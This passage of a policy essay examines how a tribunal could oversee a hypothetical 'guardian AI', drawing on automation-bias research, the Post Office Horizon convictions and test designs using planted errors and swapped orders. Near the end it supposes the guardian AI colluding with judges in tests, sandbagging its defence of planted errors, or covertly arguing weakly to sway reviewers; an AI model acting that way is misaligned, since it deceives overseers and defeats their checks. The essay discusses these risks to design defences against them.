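A judge on the tribunal would have even more reason to protect herself from blame. If she upholds an order that turns out to be wrong, a superintelligent system has made the same mistake, but if she reverses an order and millions of people starve, the mistake is hers alone. So the habit of overriding that researchers saw in bail courts may not carry over to the tribunal.

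Suggestions attributed to an AI system can strongly sway even very experienced doctors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists correctly rated 82% of scans when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists correctly rated 80% and 20%.

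There is less evidence about judges who use language models. The people in the earlier study of default judgments caught most of their AI assistant's mistakes. In July 2025, however, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained false quotations and other errors. They later told the Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT for one ruling and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, for the other, and that both drafts were issued before the usual checks. Lawyers in the cases had noticed the errors. Two incidents are too few to show how often this happens, but they suggest that the losing side should receive every document the judges relied on.

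### What changes when the machine is nearly always right

Suppose a judge overrides half of the wrong recommendations and a quarter of the right ones. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases as the recommendations become more accurate while her ability to notice errors stays the same.

| Accuracy of the recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Share of overrides that help |
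|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 150 of 300 | 175 of 700 | 46% |
| 90% | 50 of 100 | 225 of 900 | 18% |
| 99% | 5 of 10 | about 248 of 990 | 2% |

In the last row, she would be wrong 49 times out of 50 when she overrode the machine. If she learned this, she would probably stop overriding it, and she might then stop looking for errors too. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in 1993 that people monitoring an automated system in a simulated cockpit missed far more of its failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied, because constant reliability gave them less reason to keep checking.

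The danger probably changes as the machine improves. A judge reviewing a risk score intervenes too often, but she may stop intervening at all when a guardian AI has been right for years. Nobody could then tell from her rulings whether she had weighed the evidence or only trusted the AI's track record.

### The Post Office convictions

British courts have already trusted a computer system in this way, and people were wrongly convicted. From 1999 the Post Office installed accounting software called Horizon in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting, even though faults in the software could cause these shortfalls. Flinders recounts in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* that in 2024, after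 more than 100 successful appeals, the government introduced legislation to overturn about 900 convictions.

Until 2000, section 69 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* required anyone relying on a computer's records to show that it had been working properly. After Parliament repealed the section, an older common law presumption returned. The legal commentator David Allen Green explains in *Computer says guilty* (2023) that the defendant again had to show that the computer was not operating correctly.

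A defendant could rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu, which built Horizon, held the records that might have shown one. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, complained to the court several times that the Post Office had not disclosed enough about the system. The trial went ahead, a jury convicted her, and a judge sent her to prison in November 2010, while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

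Each court also saw only the case in front of it. One missing sum looks like theft, but hundreds of similar shortfalls in branches with the same new software should have made somebody suspicious. Many subpostmasters have said that staff on the Post Office's helpline told them nobody else was having such problems.

### Reform of the presumption

Between January and April 2025, the government asked for evidence on the presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames the convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and notes that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court. It warns that cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, but accepts that reform could help defendants challenge computer evidence.

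In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have removed the presumption. Prosecutors would have had to offer "a reasonable demonstration" that their hardware and software were reliable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing by the law reform charity JUSTICE, supported the idea and said that AI and deepfakes made it more urgent.

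By the next debate, on 10 March, peers expected the government to change the rules of criminal procedure instead. According to Parallel Parliament, one peer complained that this would leave in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a computer error could prove it without access to the system. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, planned to discuss ways to encourage compliance with the existing conditions for admitting computer evidence, according to its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026). The agenda placed the subject under the part of the rules on hearsay, which the committee's June amendments, mostly in force since 5 October, left unchanged. The presumption that computer evidence is reliable still appears to be in place.

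American rule-makers have also moved slowly. In May 2026 the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided to study its proposed rule on machine-generated evidence further, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026). Utah adopted its own rule on such evidence in March.

A tribunal that upheld any order it could not check would be applying much the same presumption to the guardian AI. Horizon was ordinary software with ordinary bugs, so its failure is weak evidence of how often a guardian AI would be wrong. The more useful comparison is who held the evidence. The tribunal could refuse to presume that an order was sound unless the guardian AI had opened its records to the appealing country.

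How much the judges demand could also depend on the type of system. In a proposal to the British government, the academic project Probable Futures set out three tiers of scrutiny, with the closest for complex systems that deal in probabilities and the lightest for regulated devices that follow fixed rules. The monsoon forecast would get the closest scrutiny and a rain gauge the lightest.

A legal duty to prove reliability may not be enough either. In 1998, while section 69 was still in force, a court convicted Patricia Owen of stealing £6,000 from a branch that used Capture, an earlier Post Office program. She died in 2003. Her case is now before the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office opposes the appeal. If the judges overturn the conviction, the formally stricter rule will have failed to protect her.

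### Reviewers who lose practice

Even skilled reviewers may get worse once they have a machine to rely on. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had started using AI in colonoscopies. The AI marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The researchers counted how often doctors working without it found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards.

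The fall is worrying because all 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the researchers did not randomly assign who used the AI. The patients before and after were different people, and the centres did many more examinations in the second period, so tiredness or a change in the mix of patients might explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill in. Researchers would need a randomised trial to be confident that the AI caused the fall.

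If an AI assistant summarised every file for them, judges could lose the habit of reading a long file for themselves, or of noticing that a reply evades an objection, through lack of practice. The tribunal could have its judges decide some cases each month without AI help. That would keep them in practice and show whether their skills were getting worse.

### Can oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that human oversight of them often does harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that relied on people to supervise algorithms. He argues that people cannot do what the policies require, because they defer to the algorithms and override them at the wrong times. He also argues that the policies reassure everyone that somebody is in control, which lets a government adopt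 a tool that the public would otherwise reject. When the tool fails, he says, the blame falls on the official who was supposed to catch the error instead of on the people who chose the tool.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that any human oversight they propose will work. The public should then be able to review the justification and evidence before the agency adopts the tool.

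*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person, along with others such as treating people with dignity and making sure somebody is accountable. It argues that the law should specify which job the human has, because a person who can explain a decision kindly may be useless at correcting it. A country that lost its appeal might value a fair hearing even if the judges couldn't improve on the forecast. But states would mislead that country if they presented the hearing as a check on whether the forecast was right.

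Johann Laux (2023) agrees that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or biased, and proposes designing institutions to allow for this. These institutions could limit overseers' terms, have groups decide instead of individuals, and have somebody oversee the overseers.

The field studies partly support Green, since most of the bail judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm. But a minority did better, so he would be wrong to write off every reviewer. His warning applies strongly to a guardian AI, because states might grant it wider powers on the understanding that judges would review how it used them. The states could also apply his remedy by testing the tribunal on invented cases before the mandate began, and refusing to start if the judges failed.

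### Why the number of reversals proves nothing

The share of appeals that the tribunal upholds or reverses is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't show whether the judges really review the cases. Two tribunals could each hear 200 appeals, in 10 of which the guardian AI was wrong, and each reverse 10 orders, or 5%. The first tribunal reverses 8 of the wrong orders and 2 of the right ones. The judges on the second never read the files but reverse one order in twenty to look independent, so they usually reverse at most one of the wrong orders.

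In general, the reversal rate is

*R* = *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*,

where *w* is the share of appeals in which the guardian AI was wrong, *a* is the share of wrong orders that the judges reverse, and *b* is the share of right orders that they reverse. Anyone can observe *R*, but many combinations of the other three numbers produce it. The win rates of American agencies had the same weakness.

Few reversals may mean that the guardian AI decides well, that it withdraws doubtful orders before the hearing, or that the judges are idle. If the states set a target of, say, 10%, judges could meet it by reversing the cases that nobody would complain about. To learn whether the judges really review, somebody has to measure *a* and *b* separately.

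### Planted errors

Airport security services test their screeners with software that adds pictures of guns or knives to X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screeners notice them. An independent inspector could test the tribunal in the same way, by adding test appeals to its ordinary work.

Suppose she prepares 80 files based on old orders with known outcomes. She leaves 40 sound and plants an error in each of the other 40 that makes the order wrong, such as rainfall data from a different region. The judges do not know which appeals are tests.

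| Test files | Reversed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 with a planted error | 30 | 75% | about 60% to 86% |
| 40 sound | 8 | 20% | about 10% to 35% |

The likelihood ratio is 75 ÷ 20, or 3.75. With so few files, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to about 7. Even 2 is above the 1.65 that judges needed in the earlier example with 159 appeals. In that example, a tribunal with these rates would correct 45 wrong decisions and reverse about 20 right ones, cutting total errors from 100 to about 75.

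The 40 sound files matter as much as the others. A judge who reversed every order would catch all the planted errors, but she would also reverse all the sound orders, so her ratio would be 1.

The judges may also be worse at catching some kinds of error than their average suggests. Perhaps they caught 19 of 20 errors in the documents, such as an unanswered objection, but only 11 of 20 in the forecasts. If they reversed 20% of sound orders of each kind, their ratio would be 4.75 for documents and 2.75 for forecasts. The states would then know to place less confidence in the rulings on forecasts.

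It is harder to plant an error in a forecast that no human understands. The inspector could run a copy of the guardian AI's model with false sea temperatures and submit the result as an order. She would not need to understand the model to know that its inputs were wrong. But this only tests whether judges notice bad inputs. If the model represents clouds wrongly, she could not imitate that error, and a good score would be little evidence that the judges would catch it.

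Once *a* and *b* are known, the ordinary reversal rate becomes more informative. If the judges reversed 25% of their real appeals, the guardian AI was wrong in about

(25 − 20) ÷ (75 − 20) = 9%

of them, assuming that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. The estimate is rough, since a false-reversal rate of 10% instead of 20% would raise it to 23%.

The comparison can also expose judges who behave differently in tests. Suppose they reversed 20% of the sound test files but only 5% of the real orders appealed to them. If they had treated both alike, they would have reversed about 20% of the real orders even if every order was right. Either the test files looked more suspicious than real ones, or the judges recognised the tests and were more willing to reverse when nothing was at stake.

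The judges might easily recognise a test case, because a real appeal against a spraying ban would be in the news and a test would not. The inspector could instead use smaller disputes that few people follow, with lawyers who play the parties and keep the test secret. Tests would also take time, making up a third of the tribunal's work if it heard 80 test files and 159 real appeals a year.

The guardian AI would recognize the test orders because it had never issued them. If it took part in the test hearings, it could tip off the judges, or defend the planted errors badly so that the tribunal looked alert. The inspector should therefore use a separate system to argue for the test orders, and the guardian AI should neither see them nor help design them.

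Judges will learn to find the kinds of error the inspector usually plants. If half of the errors are rainfall data from the wrong region, judges will check the region first, and their score will rise even if they get no better at finding other errors. The inspector should retire each kind of error after a few uses and invent new ones, preferably based on mistakes that real appeals have revealed. The results can also go out of date when the guardian AI changes.

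Detecting a decline also takes many files. If the judges' catch rate fell from 75% to 60%, two rounds with 40 planted errors each would probably not show a statistically significant difference. The inspector would need about 150 planted errors in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline, which is more than a small tribunal could hear in a year. She could combine several years' results, but she would then learn of the decline late.

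### The same file with opposite orders

In the monsoon case, nobody knows which order is right, so the inspector cannot mark a file as sound or wrong, but she can still run a swap test. She gives two panels of judges the same evidence, but one panel reads an order that forbids the spraying and the other reads an order that allows it. An AI system writes the best reasons it can for each order. The judges have to decide whether the forecast risk is above a fixed threshold, so at least one of the orders must be wrong.

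If both panels uphold the order in front of them, the tribunal isn't really reviewing, because the outcome depended on what the guardian AI had ordered and the evidence made no difference. Both panels may uphold their orders by chance in one close case, so the inspector should repeat the test with other files. The table shows what she could expect from 40 pairs.

| Result | Judges with the rates above | Judges who uphold everything | Judges who toss a coin |
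|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders upheld | 8 | 40 | 10 |
| One upheld, one reversed | 26 | 0 | 20 |
| Both orders reversed | 6 | 0 | 10 |

The first column uses the 75% and 20% reversal rates from the planted-error test. If the two panels decide independently, they will both uphold in (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.20) = 20% of pairs and both reverse in 0.75 × 0.20 = 15%.

The inspector can also work backwards from the results to the judges' reversal rates. If the panels both upheld 8 pairs and both reversed 6, the only two rates that fit are 75% and 20%. This measures how well the judges tell right orders from wrong ones, and she doesn't need to know the right answer to any case. She cannot tell which rate belongs to the wrong orders, though, since judges who reversed 75% of right orders and 20% of wrong ones would produce the same counts. The calculation also assumes that all files are equally hard,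 which they won't be, and chance could change these counts a good deal.

A swap test is fair only where the judges are supposed to answer the question themselves. If they only have to decide whether an order was reasonable, they could honestly uphold both orders, because reasonable people might forbid the spraying or allow it. Two approvals would then show how much room the standard of review leaves the guardian AI. If the judges upheld both orders in nearly every pair, states might decide that the standard was too lenient.

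The inspector could also change which country appeals while keeping the evidence the same. If a panel lifts the ban for a rich country and upholds it for a poor one, the judges are responding to something other than the forecast.

The panels must not discuss the case with each other, and both orders have to look real. If judges know which order the guardian AI issued, they can uphold it and reverse the other without reading the evidence, and still score very well on the test. The test therefore works best before an order becomes public, or on invented disputes. The system that writes the reasons could also reveal which order is real by arguing less well for the one it believes is wrong. A weaker AI system might do this by accident, while a copy of the guardian AI could do it on purpose, influencing the judges in ways the inspector would not notice. The inspector could have separate copies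 write the two orders, without telling either copy about the other, and check whether outside readers who had not seen the evidence could guess which order was real.
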